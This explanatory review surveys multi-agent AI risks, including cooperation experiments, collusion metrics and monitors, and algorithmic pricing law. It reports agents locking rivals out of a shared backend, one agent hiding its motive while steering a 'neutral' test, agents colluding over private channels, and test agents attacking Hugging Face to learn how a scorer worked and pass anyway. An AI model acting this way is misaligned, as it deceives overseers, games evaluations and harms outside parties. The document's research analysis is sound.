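Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 risks, which they group mainly by the kind of breakdown: agents exploiting incentives, groups reaching biased conclusions, and teams lacking a procedure for handling ambiguity or conflict. One group can therefore include failures with different causes. The incentive group, for example, includes tacit collusion, which depends on how others respond, and agents leaving burdensome work to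 others, which a local optimiser would also do.

### Unable or unwilling to help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built an environment in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one language model work for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. An agent can look up who holds a piece, ask for it, and send pieces to others while keeping its own copies. It can take any number of actions in a round.

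Each completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending a piece does not change the sender's own revenue, but it can raise the group's, and every agent has instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue. The best policy is for each agent to ask every holder for whatever it is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task takes two rounds this way, so the ten agents should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A scripted version of the policy completed 204 on average, which the researchers use as the ceiling.

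They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made the requests, the agents still had to decide what to send. When software fulfilled the requests, the agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Fulfilment automated |
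|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9% of the ceiling without automation. When its requests were automated, it scored 15.2%, so a failure to ask was not the main problem. Automating fulfilment raised its score to 94.9%, so o3 could work out what it needed, ask for it and submit the result. The remaining explanation is that o3 agents did not send one another enough information. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, did well when software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself, which suggests it was bad at making requests rather than unwilling to share.

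Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as mainly unwilling to cooperate, but the evidence is weaker. It had answered 95% of requests before, yet its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it held every piece, down from 95%. An agent that was only withholding information would have no reason to stop submitting its own finished tasks. o3-mini may have been unable to keep up with the automatic requests, which would be a lack of competence.

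The share of requests that an agent answers is, on its own, a poor guide to how many tasks it completes. GPT-5-mini answered 45% of requests and completed more than twice as many tasks as o3, which answered 60%. Output also had almost no correlation with general ability, as measured by scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking (r = 0.16), though the eight models, all from 2025, are too few to rule out a relationship.

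A group can also fail to pool information even when every member is willing to share it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other Anthropic models. Single agents that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. So the models could weigh the evidence, but the groups often failed to share the facts that only one agent knew, or gave them too little weight against an apparent consensus.

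Agents can avoid conflict without cooperating. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes that were never merged into the shared code, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked extensively on one another's files.

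### Which fixes helped

Yadav and colleagues tried three small changes. The first added an explicit protocol to the instructions, telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid from each agent the other agents' revenue, public system messages and its own earlier private notes. These are the results, again as a share of the ceiling.

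| Model | No change | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

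The protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, and o3 was the only model it helped more than the other changes did. Hiding information was the most effective change for o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, perhaps because its agents had used the public signals to coordinate.

The researchers conclude that protocols help agents that lack competence and bonuses help agents that lack willingness. The results fit this conclusion only loosely. GPT-5-mini gained most from the protocol, even though it had reached 95% of the ceiling when software fulfilled its requests, which suggests that it could already ask and submit. The protocol also includes an instruction to send what others request, so it may have worked by clarifying what the instruction to cooperate required.

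For o3, the bonus is better evidence of unwillingness than the automation alone, because it gives the agent a reason to send information without making it easier to send. However, the share of requests that o3 answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. Some of the improvement therefore came from o3 finishing its own work, which the bonus did not reward. A useful control would mention sharing just as prominently but offer no money for it.

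### Whether pointless withholding is strategic

An o3 agent gains nothing in a round by withholding a piece of information. But the agents interact for 20 rounds, so it could get something in return later. The private notes of o3 agents suggest that they often aimed for this. One wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". A search found phrases about withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

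If the notes reflect what drove the choice, this withholding is strategic, because the agent is trying to change what others do. It is also a mistake, because ten copies of the agent that wait for one another to send first all earn less. Another o3 agent wrote that it would await replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders always keep a copy of what they send.

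Notes may be a justification that the model produced after the fact, as with the sellers that described stable cooperation while losing money. To check whether an agent is bargaining, a tester could replace nine of the agents with scripts. The scripts would answer every request in half of the runs, and only requests from agents that had answered them in the other half. If an agent withholds just as much under both rules, it is not adjusting to how others respond. If the amount it withholds changes with the rule, that would be evidence of bargaining.

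The agent might instead have wanted to outperform the others, since every agent could see everyone's revenue. Hiding the revenue raised o3's output only from 17% to 21% of the ceiling, so rivalry over visible earnings is unlikely to be the main cause. o3-mini's notes give little support for either bargaining or rivalry. The search found deliberate withholding in only 0.1% of them, which is another reason to suspect that o3-mini failed to keep up.

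### Similar agents that make the same choice

Copies of one model often do the same thing in the same situation, even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once and asked them to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch in the code repository the same name. In another swarm, which was free to create anything impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Matching choices like these are usually harmless, but they become a problem when the agents share something that only a few can use at a time.

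In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

Manheim's simplest model of accidental steering describes this kind of failure. In the model, each agent's effort helps until the total passes a threshold, after which more effort does harm, and no agent can pass the threshold alone. Suppose a system can handle 100 requests per second. Three agents sending 30 each cause no trouble, but a fourth brings the total to 120 and overloads the system. Each agent could correctly conclude from working alone that 30 requests per second is safe.

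The flooded queue, which Anthropic presents as a failure of conformity, may not depend on the agents being similar. If every other agent is making 30 requests per second, an agent that makes one will rarely get in. Flooding the queue can therefore be a best response for any agent, as undercutting is in the two-price game. Running the same queue with several different models would help distinguish the two explanations. If the queue still floods, the incentive is enough to explain it, but if the models spread out their requests, the similarity of the original agents mattered.

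The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case. When Anthropic let agents communicate during a repeated version, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similarity alone does not determine whether agents defect, since identical deterministic learners can also end up cooperating permanently. The agents may have reasoned the same way independently, or each may have expected the others to defect. If they knew which round was last, they may also have concluded that cooperating no longer benefited them.

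Pairing one agent with a script that always cooperates, and telling the agent so, would narrow down why it defects. A local optimiser would still defect, since cooperating is a dominated action. An agent that defected only to protect itself would have no reason to keep defecting. Making the length of the game random would test whether the last round mattered, and giving the agents different backgrounds would test whether they defected together because they were alike.

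### Three agents and one backend

Agents with incompatible instructions do not necessarily fight. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model each had to move the same backend, the part of a service that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language. Each copy was told to use a different language from the others and at first did not know about them. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

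At most one agent could achieve its goal. A pure local optimiser would treat the others' changes like a recurring fault and keep reinstalling its own version. But all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped the others' programs, disguised their own to protect them, and in many episodes locked the others out. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access to avoid "an infinite deploy war". This is anticipatory conflict, because the agent bases its action on what it expects the others to do next.

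Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the dispute remained unsettled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents running Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, then removed their harmful programs and asked a human to decide.

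Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to the agents' failure to consider one another's goals, so the fighting was not simply a result of their taking one another into account. An agent that sees its work disappear and wrongly assumes sabotage does model its rival, but inaccurately. Correcting that model can end the fight even while the instructions still conflict. A tester could check this by telling the agents from the start what instructions the others have. If the attacks stop, the false belief was causing them, but if they continue, the incompatible objectives may be enough to cause them.

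Agents that reach a truce may still be acting strategically. In some Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview episodes, one agent won by force, then undid what it had done and negotiated. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to let a performance test decide. The agent that favoured the language Rust proposed neutral-looking criteria on which it expected Rust to win, and warned itself not to let that motive show. The others accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. An observer who counted only attacks would have called this cooperation.

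### Measuring whether a coalition benefits

When some members of a team may be working together against the rest, an analyst can check who gains from the team's choices. *Colosseum* provides a measure of this for tasks in which agents discuss a plan before committing to actions. In one of its settings, each agent claims at most one software ticket. Each agent is better suited to some tickets than others, and the team loses points if two agents claim the same one.

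The framework's basic definition of collusion compares the team's total reward F under normal operation, x*, with its reward after the coalition has made its choices, x. The coalition colludes if

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a positive amount that the analyst chooses. Two incompetent agents could meet this condition without coordinating at all, so the researchers also measure who benefits. Let rᵢ be the part of the reward that agent i is responsible for. Its regret is the external regret of its one final choice:

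δᵢ(x) = max over a of rᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x),

where a is any action open to agent i and x₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The coalition advantage is then

average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it.

Suppose two suspected colluders could each have gained 1 by switching tickets, while the other four agents could each have gained 3. The coalition advantage is 3 − 1 = 2. Since nobody can retaliate after the final choice, holding the others' actions fixed is less of a problem than in the repeated pricing games. But the measure can miss a coalition that claims the best tickets. If agents lose reward by duplicating a claim, the others gain nothing by choosing those tickets too, so their regret is zero even though they are worse off.

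To test whether agents collude without being told to, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting any improper use for it. They compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. Another language model scored the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the private channel raised this score by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but this could easily be chance (interval −0.52 to 1.19). It rose for 11 of the 19 models, compared with the nine or ten expected if the channel had no effect.

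So the private channel changed what agents said more clearly than what they did. Some of the higher scores may also reflect ordinary teamwork. In an example the researchers give, an agent in a group without instructions to collude privately suggests that the pair "avoid duplicates and cover more ground". The same message would look helpful on the public channel. On 36 transcripts, the judging model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but humans can misread private coordination too.

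GPT-4.1-mini is a possible exception. When the researchers increased its runs from 10 random starting points to 50, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its first results were high, so they treat the finding as exploratory. Two agents with a private channel can also exchange more information, which might improve their choices even if they don't intend to disadvantage the rest. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone can read would separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

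Instructions to collude had a larger effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least 1 point, also for 15. But agents often planned to collude and then did not choose the actions that would have benefited them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". With the model Kimi-K2-Instruct, letting the colluders act first barely improved their results. Better actions were available to them, so they failed because they coordinated poorly.

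What a coalition achieves also depends on the actions available to its members. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reached their goals more reliably than coalitions of department agents, who controlled less. A coalition that does no damage may therefore have no harmful aim, pursue one incompetently, or lack the power to achieve it. The analyst has to read its messages and check its available actions to tell which.

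One experiment removed the secrecy but left the private channel open. A monitoring model read the private messages of agents instructed to collude and used the public channel to report any coalition planning. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 across 40 paired runs. This drop is stronger evidence than the conversations alone that secret coordination produced the advantage. But the test applies only to colluders that depend on secret messages, and agents in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices using only a public board.

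All these calculations assume that the analyst already knows which agents belong to the coalition. In a real system, an analyst who tried every pair would find some with a high advantage by chance. With six agents there are 15 pairs, and with 20 there are 190. The analyst should choose suspects on other evidence, such as their messages, and then measure their advantage in new runs.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

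In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

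Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. According to the investigators, the agents' main motive for the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. The agents knew the attack was outside what they were supposed to do. They joined because they thought the results would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

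Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A local optimiser maximising only its own score would not do this. Some of the volunteers had little to lose, since they were running out of resources or expected the scorer to reject their work. That made their sacrifice smaller but doesn't explain why they volunteered, because an agent with nothing to gain for itself would have had no reason to do so.

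The behaviour fits collusion in the sense of unauthorised coordination towards a shared end, but not every participant needs to have been strategic. Agents that persuaded others to take risks were acting strategically, because they chose their actions for the effect on other agents. An agent that complied may have just treated the request as an instruction. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* OpenAI's view that training models to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents. Huang and colleagues saw similar deference in their simulations, where agents abandoned plans that met the required standards once an apparent authority preferred another.

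A harmless simulation could distinguish deference from concern for the group. The tester would ask an agent to give up its own score for an experiment, and in half of the runs would tell it that no other agent could use the result. The agent is deferring to the request if it complies equally often in both cases, and acting for the group if it complies only when others benefit.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents in general would behave this way. Anderson points out that an agent probably found the others only if it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the 1,200 were not a random sample. The participants were also copies of two models, and copies in similar situations may make the same decision without persuading one another. The large number of messages shows that they coordinated, but not how many would have acted the same way alone.

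Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, which were too long for people to review in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Some of the model's errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators worry that it described the participants' reasoning too charitably and overstated how impressive their coordination was. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why each agent took part.

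## Choosing a remedy and assigning responsibility

Two sellers that charge 1.80 instead of 1.473 harm buyers equally whether the prospect of retaliation deters them from cutting prices or they have not found a profitable price cut. In the logit market, with the number of buyers set to one as before, buyers lose about 0.291 per period. Buyers' total benefit under logit demand is the natural logarithm of the sum of the weights, divided by 4. The two sellers gain 0.207 of the loss, and nobody gets the other 0.084. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause lets these losses continue and may add new ones.

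### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy that addresses it | Likely result if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers have overlooked a profitable cut | More independent random testing, or a different learning rule | Sellers that retaliate can return to the high price when the testing fades |
| Sellers fear retaliation | Less memory, patience or information about rivals, or new market rules | Sellers that never reacted to rivals keep their prices |
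| Agents have incompatible objectives | Compatible instructions | Agents that collude or lack competence carry on as before |
| Agents coordinate through messages | Closing or monitoring the channel | Agents with conflicting instructions lose a way to reach a truce |

Suppose a regulator believes that sellers fear retaliation, and forbids pricing programs to use rivals' prices. Douglas and colleagues warn that such a ban may not prevent high prices, because their simple learners reached high prices without any information about a rival. If the sellers had only overlooked a price cut, buyers would keep paying 1.80 while the regulator believed it had solved the problem. A ban on weighing future profit could also fail, because sellers whose estimates adjust at different speeds can keep prices high while ignoring the future.

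Even after a correct diagnosis, a remedy can be too weak. Suppose two sellers have a discount factor of 0.95 per period, and each would respond to the other's price cut from 1.80 to 1.61 by permanently charging 1.473. A regulator could weaken this threat by delaying the release of price data, so that a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra profit for longer. The delay would have to reach 27 periods before a price cut became profitable. The rival might not need the data, since the cut would immediately reduce its sales by about a third.

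The effectiveness of entry by new sellers depends less on the diagnosis, because entry both disrupts threats and lowers the competitive price. However, a regulator can rarely create a competitor on demand.

In teams of agents, the wrong remedy can remove something useful. The agents that fought over a backend had incompatible instructions, and many of them ended the fight by negotiating. Closing their communication channel to prevent collusion would have left the conflict unresolved and made a truce harder to reach. Protocols and sharing bonuses help only when agents don't know how to cooperate or have no reason to.

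### Requiring learning rules that cannot collude

A regulator could try to avoid diagnosis by requiring every seller to use a learning rule that cannot sustain a high price. Domination-avoiding rules are one candidate, because Nisan and Zerah proved that prices in the logit market end up near the competitive level when both sellers use them. Firms could submit a formal proof that their program belongs to the permitted class. They could instead keep their program and attach a second one that monitors it, as the economists Chassang and Ortner proposed in 2023. The two programs together would have to meet a regret guarantee.

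Such a requirement would work against both causes of a high price. A seller would have to find a price cut it had overlooked, or make one it had avoided for fear of retaliation.

The drawback is that these programs cannot accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Nisan and Zerah compare this to failing the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists eating one sweet gets two. For example, a new shop might charge a low introductory price to attract customers who will return. In each period, the regular price would have earned more from the customers present, so a domination-avoiding program would learn to drop the offer, even if it would have paid for itself within a year. Buyers would then lose the discount. The designer could prevent this by adding the value of future customers to the program's payoff, but the regulator would then have to check that the added value did not also include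 the benefit of avoiding a price war.

Outside markets, the lost cooperation may be the system's purpose, as with the coding agents that share a test suite or with autonomous navigation, which Nisan and Zerah mention. A requirement of this kind therefore suits agents whose cooperation harms outsiders, such as competing sellers, but would be a poor general standard for learning agents.

It would also have to bind every seller in the market. A patient seller can lead a compliant one to a high price, as the seller with randomly chosen prices did, without either program making a threat. A regulator that checked only the compliant program would find nothing wrong with it.

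### Auditing a seller's regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose checking a seller's results instead of its code. They regard a seller as non-collusive if its behaviour is close to a best response to the market it faces. Each seller has to meet this standard whatever the other sellers do.

The audit needs three records for each period: the price the seller charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which its program could have chosen each permitted price. It requires neither the demand formula nor the rival's prices. From these records, the auditor estimates the seller's swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. For a seller with unit cost c, the regret over T periods is

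Σ over p of { max over p′ of (1/T) Σ πₜ(p) × [ (p′ − c) × xₜ(p′) − (p − c) × xₜ(p) ] }.

Here πₜ(p) is the probability of charging p in period t, and xₜ(p) is what the seller would have sold at that price. The auditor sees sales only at the price charged. To estimate sales at each price, it divides the observed sales by the probability of the price charged and enters zero for every other price. Sales at prices the program seldom chose therefore get more weight, and the estimates are correct on average.

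In the two-seller market, for example, the rival always charges 1.80. The seller has a unit cost of 1 and 15 permitted prices. It charges 1.80 in 86% of periods and each of the other 14 prices in 1%.

1. In 10,000 periods, the seller charges 1.61 about 100 times and sells 0.596 each time. Each of these sales counts as 0.596/0.01, or 59.6. Spread over all 10,000 periods, that gives an average of 0.596.
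2. The estimated profit at 1.61 is therefore (1.61 − 1) × 0.596, or about 0.364.
3. At 1.80 the seller sells 0.408 and earns (1.80 − 1) × 0.408, or about 0.327.
4. Each period at 1.80 has a regret of 0.364 − 0.327, or about 0.037. The random tests lose almost as much on average, so the seller's regret over all periods is also about 0.037.

The regulator chooses a target for regret, for example 0.01 per period. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the sum is at most twice the target, here 0.02. The seller at 1.80 fails this test. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is below 0.01 will very probably pass, and one whose regret is above 0.02 at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

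The failure does not show why the seller charges 1.80. Regret is calculated with the rival's price held fixed, so it is 0.037 whether the seller fears retaliation or has overlooked a price cut. The auditor would need a further test, such as a forced price cut, to tell these explanations apart.

Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers that optimise badly will fail their test. They argue that effective learning methods are readily available and that a firm has no good business reason to use a bad one. If the penalty for failing is only an order to adopt a method with low swap regret, the regulator can correct the price without knowing why the seller failed. The reason still matters for assigning blame and for any remedy that leaves the program in place.

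#### Unknown costs

A regulator seldom knows a seller's exact cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range is most favourable to the seller. In the example, if the cost could be as high as 1.10, the gain from moving away from a price of 1.80 would shrink from 0.037 to about 0.021. If it could be as high as 1.38, the gain would vanish, because 1.80 is the best response for a seller with that cost. With a wide range, the audit can therefore clear a seller whose actual cost doesn't justify its high price.

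The follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), demonstrates the problem by running two Q-learning programs without memory for a million rounds. The sellers' costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The programs usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, it would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The program had the correct cost, so the seller could pass without anyone lying. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that third-party pricing software could be required to log the costs firms enter.

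#### Why the audit uses swap regret

An audit of external regret would be easier for sellers to pass, but it would miss some high prices. The follow-up proves that one seller can manipulate a rival that uses any mean-based learner, so that both charge supra-competitive prices in a constant share of rounds. Both earn more than in any equilibrium of the one-shot game, including equilibria in which they coordinate on a shared signal, yet both have vanishing external regret. They cannot both have vanishing swap regret while doing this, so an audit of swap regret would fail at least one of them.

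#### How much data the audit needs

The guarantee in both papers requires an enormous number of periods:

T = 2 ln(2k²/a) × (k × P/r)² × (1/m + 1)²,

where k is the number of permitted prices, P the highest of them, r the target regret, m the smallest probability of any price and a the accepted chance of error. With 15 prices up to 1.97, a target of 0.01, a minimum probability of 1% and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 1.6 trillion periods. A seller that changed its price every second would need some 51,000 years.

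This is a worst-case figure that allows demand to change arbitrarily from period to period. In the stable market of the example, the estimated profit at 1.61 would typically be within about 0.002 of the truth after 3.3 million periods. But the audit would still add a margin of about 7 to an estimate it compares with 0.02, so every seller would fail, including competitive ones. The published test is therefore unusable in a market like this unless its data requirement can be reduced, which Hartline and colleagues leave as an open problem. They say the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

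The random tests are another, smaller burden. For a competitive seller facing a rival at 1.473, choosing prices at random in 15% of periods would cost about 3% of its profit. The first version of the audit required every price to have some chance of being chosen. The follow-up drops this condition, but the seller still has to collect the evidence that clears it, because the auditor assumes the worst about prices the seller never charges. The auditor assumes that each of these prices would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller does use, or would have won the whole market if there is no such price. A seller that only ever charged 1.80 would therefore fail, since the auditor would assume that it could have served every buyer at 1.79.

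### Interventions on language-model sellers

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three interventions on pairs of sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1. He used the logit market and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues, one stressing profitability and the other mentioning that lower prices sell more. He ran each combination of prompt and intervention seven times, for 300 periods per run.

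The first intervention used the prompt to warn the sellers that the market was under observation. The second deducted expected damages from a seller's profit, calculated as the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection that rose with the average market price. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. The third added a competitor that set its price randomly around 1.47, which lowered the competitive benchmark for the two language models to about 1.38.

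The index in this table measures how far the average price has moved from the competitive price towards the monopoly price, so it differs from the profit-gain index. All but the last two columns refer to the profit-focused prompt.

| Intervention | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price | Average price, other prompt | Price index, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.166 |
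| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.044 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.091 |
| Random competitor | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.571 |

Damages lowered the price index more than the warning did. The damages averaged under 5% of gross profit in the last 50 periods, and a search of the sellers' plans found no clear sign that the sellers had noticed a penalty. Damages are a remedy for both kinds of seller, because a local optimiser that tries a high price earns less from it than before, and a seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation has less profit to protect.

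We can't tell from the experiment which kind of seller was involved, because no one made the rivals stop responding. The effect of the random competitor is even harder to interpret because, as Garra notes, it combines ordinary competition with disruption of the relationship between the two sellers. The random competitor also pushed prices below the competitive level, which may be further than a regulator wants.

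Garra concludes that interventions that change incentives can do more than warnings. But a seller's instructions about how to earn money also seem to matter. His table shows that, without a regulator, replacing the profit-focused prompt with the other one lowered the index by 0.735, more than either the warning or the damages did. Garra calls the estimated effects exploratory because he tested only one model, with seven runs per condition.

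*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in a different market, where two firms run by language models decided how much of two products to make, and the price of each fell as total output rose. An earlier study of this market had found that firms with different costs divide it, each specialising in one product. The new experiment covered six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with identical models and three with different ones, and ran each of three conditions 90 times.

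In the first condition, the firms had no restrictions. In the second, their prompts included a written prohibition on collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program checked the public record of outputs, prices and market shares for market division. A firm that triggered it received first a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, with a published way to return to good standing at each stage. The firms received a notice of their status every round.

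The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how specialised the firms were and how concentrated each product's market was, relative to the one-shot equilibrium. The average grade fell from 3.1 without restrictions to 1.8 with sanctions, and severe cases fell from 45 runs (50%) to 5 (5.6%). The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement.

The effect is large, but the monitoring program punished the same kind of behaviour that the grade measures. If both firms cut the output of both products by the same proportion, prices would rise while specialisation and concentration stayed the same. Firms that switched from dividing the market to restricting output together would therefore appear to have stopped colluding. Total output and consumer prices would be a better check on whether buyers benefited.

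According to the researchers, sanctions deter collusion when the probability of detection times the sanction is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In the logit market, sellers at 1.80 each gain about 0.104 per period over competition. If the regulator detects them a quarter of the time, the sanction must be at least 0.415 to offset one period of extra profit. If the regulator needs five periods to gather evidence, the sellers collect the extra profit five times, and the sanction must be at least about 2.07.

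### What the law requires when there is no agreement

In the United States, firms that arrive at high prices without agreeing on them do not break the main law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which applies to agreements. Hartline and colleagues trace this position through the case law. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion, in which firms in a concentrated market keep prices high by recognising their shared interests, is not in itself unlawful. Judge Stephen Breyer had given a practical reason in 1988, writing that such pricing is undesirable but that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

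Plaintiffs can still ask a court to infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. They need parallel conduct together with what lawyers call plus factors, such as regular communication or actions against a firm's own interest. High regret can look like the latter even when there is no agreement. A seller that keeps charging 1.80 when 1.61 would earn 11% more may seem to be following a hidden agreement, but the learners that Douglas and colleagues studied did the same without knowing that they had a competitor. An expert who presents high regret in court should therefore also test whether the seller overlooked a profitable price cut.

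#### Shared pricing software

Recent cases mostly concern competitors that use the same pricing software. The plaintiffs allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes, and they must show that the customers also agreed with one another. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* describes an emerging consensus among trial courts that pooling confidential data is decisive. Judges allowed claims against landlords using RealPage and Yardi software because each landlord had allegedly supplied private data for use in its competitors' recommendations, but dismissed claims against casino hotels where the plaintiffs did not allege pooling.

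Two federal appeals courts have since ruled differently on hotels that used the same Cendyn software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. It held that using the same software is not enough to infer an agreement, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed*. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. The plaintiffs there allege that hotels supplied current private data on prices and occupancy and accepted about 90% of the recommended rates, and that rates rose while occupancy fell.

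Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to different allegations rather than a disagreement about the law, though other commentators call them a split. The Third Circuit decided only that the case could proceed. It made no finding about how the software works and said that using a pricing algorithm is not inherently unlawful.

The government has mainly pursued limits on data. Morgan's *Looking Ahead on US Antitrust Enforcement and Tech* (2026) reports that RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 and agreed to stop sharing competitively sensitive rental information among landlords. In 2026 the department proposed a judgment against one of those landlords, Willow Bridge. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the judgment would bar the company from using non-public data from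 third parties, or from its own other properties, in pricing tools it licenses or owns. Responsibility thus falls on both the firms that use the software and the company that sells it. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* adds that the RealPage settlements treat training a model on competitors' data differently from using that data to generate recommendations.

States and cities have gone further. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement. New York has restricted landlords' use of software that coordinates rents. New Jersey passed two laws in 2026 covering algorithmic rent-setting and surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to set prices for individual customers). Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition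 Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes continued enforcement through settlements, including another proposed decree in the RealPage case.

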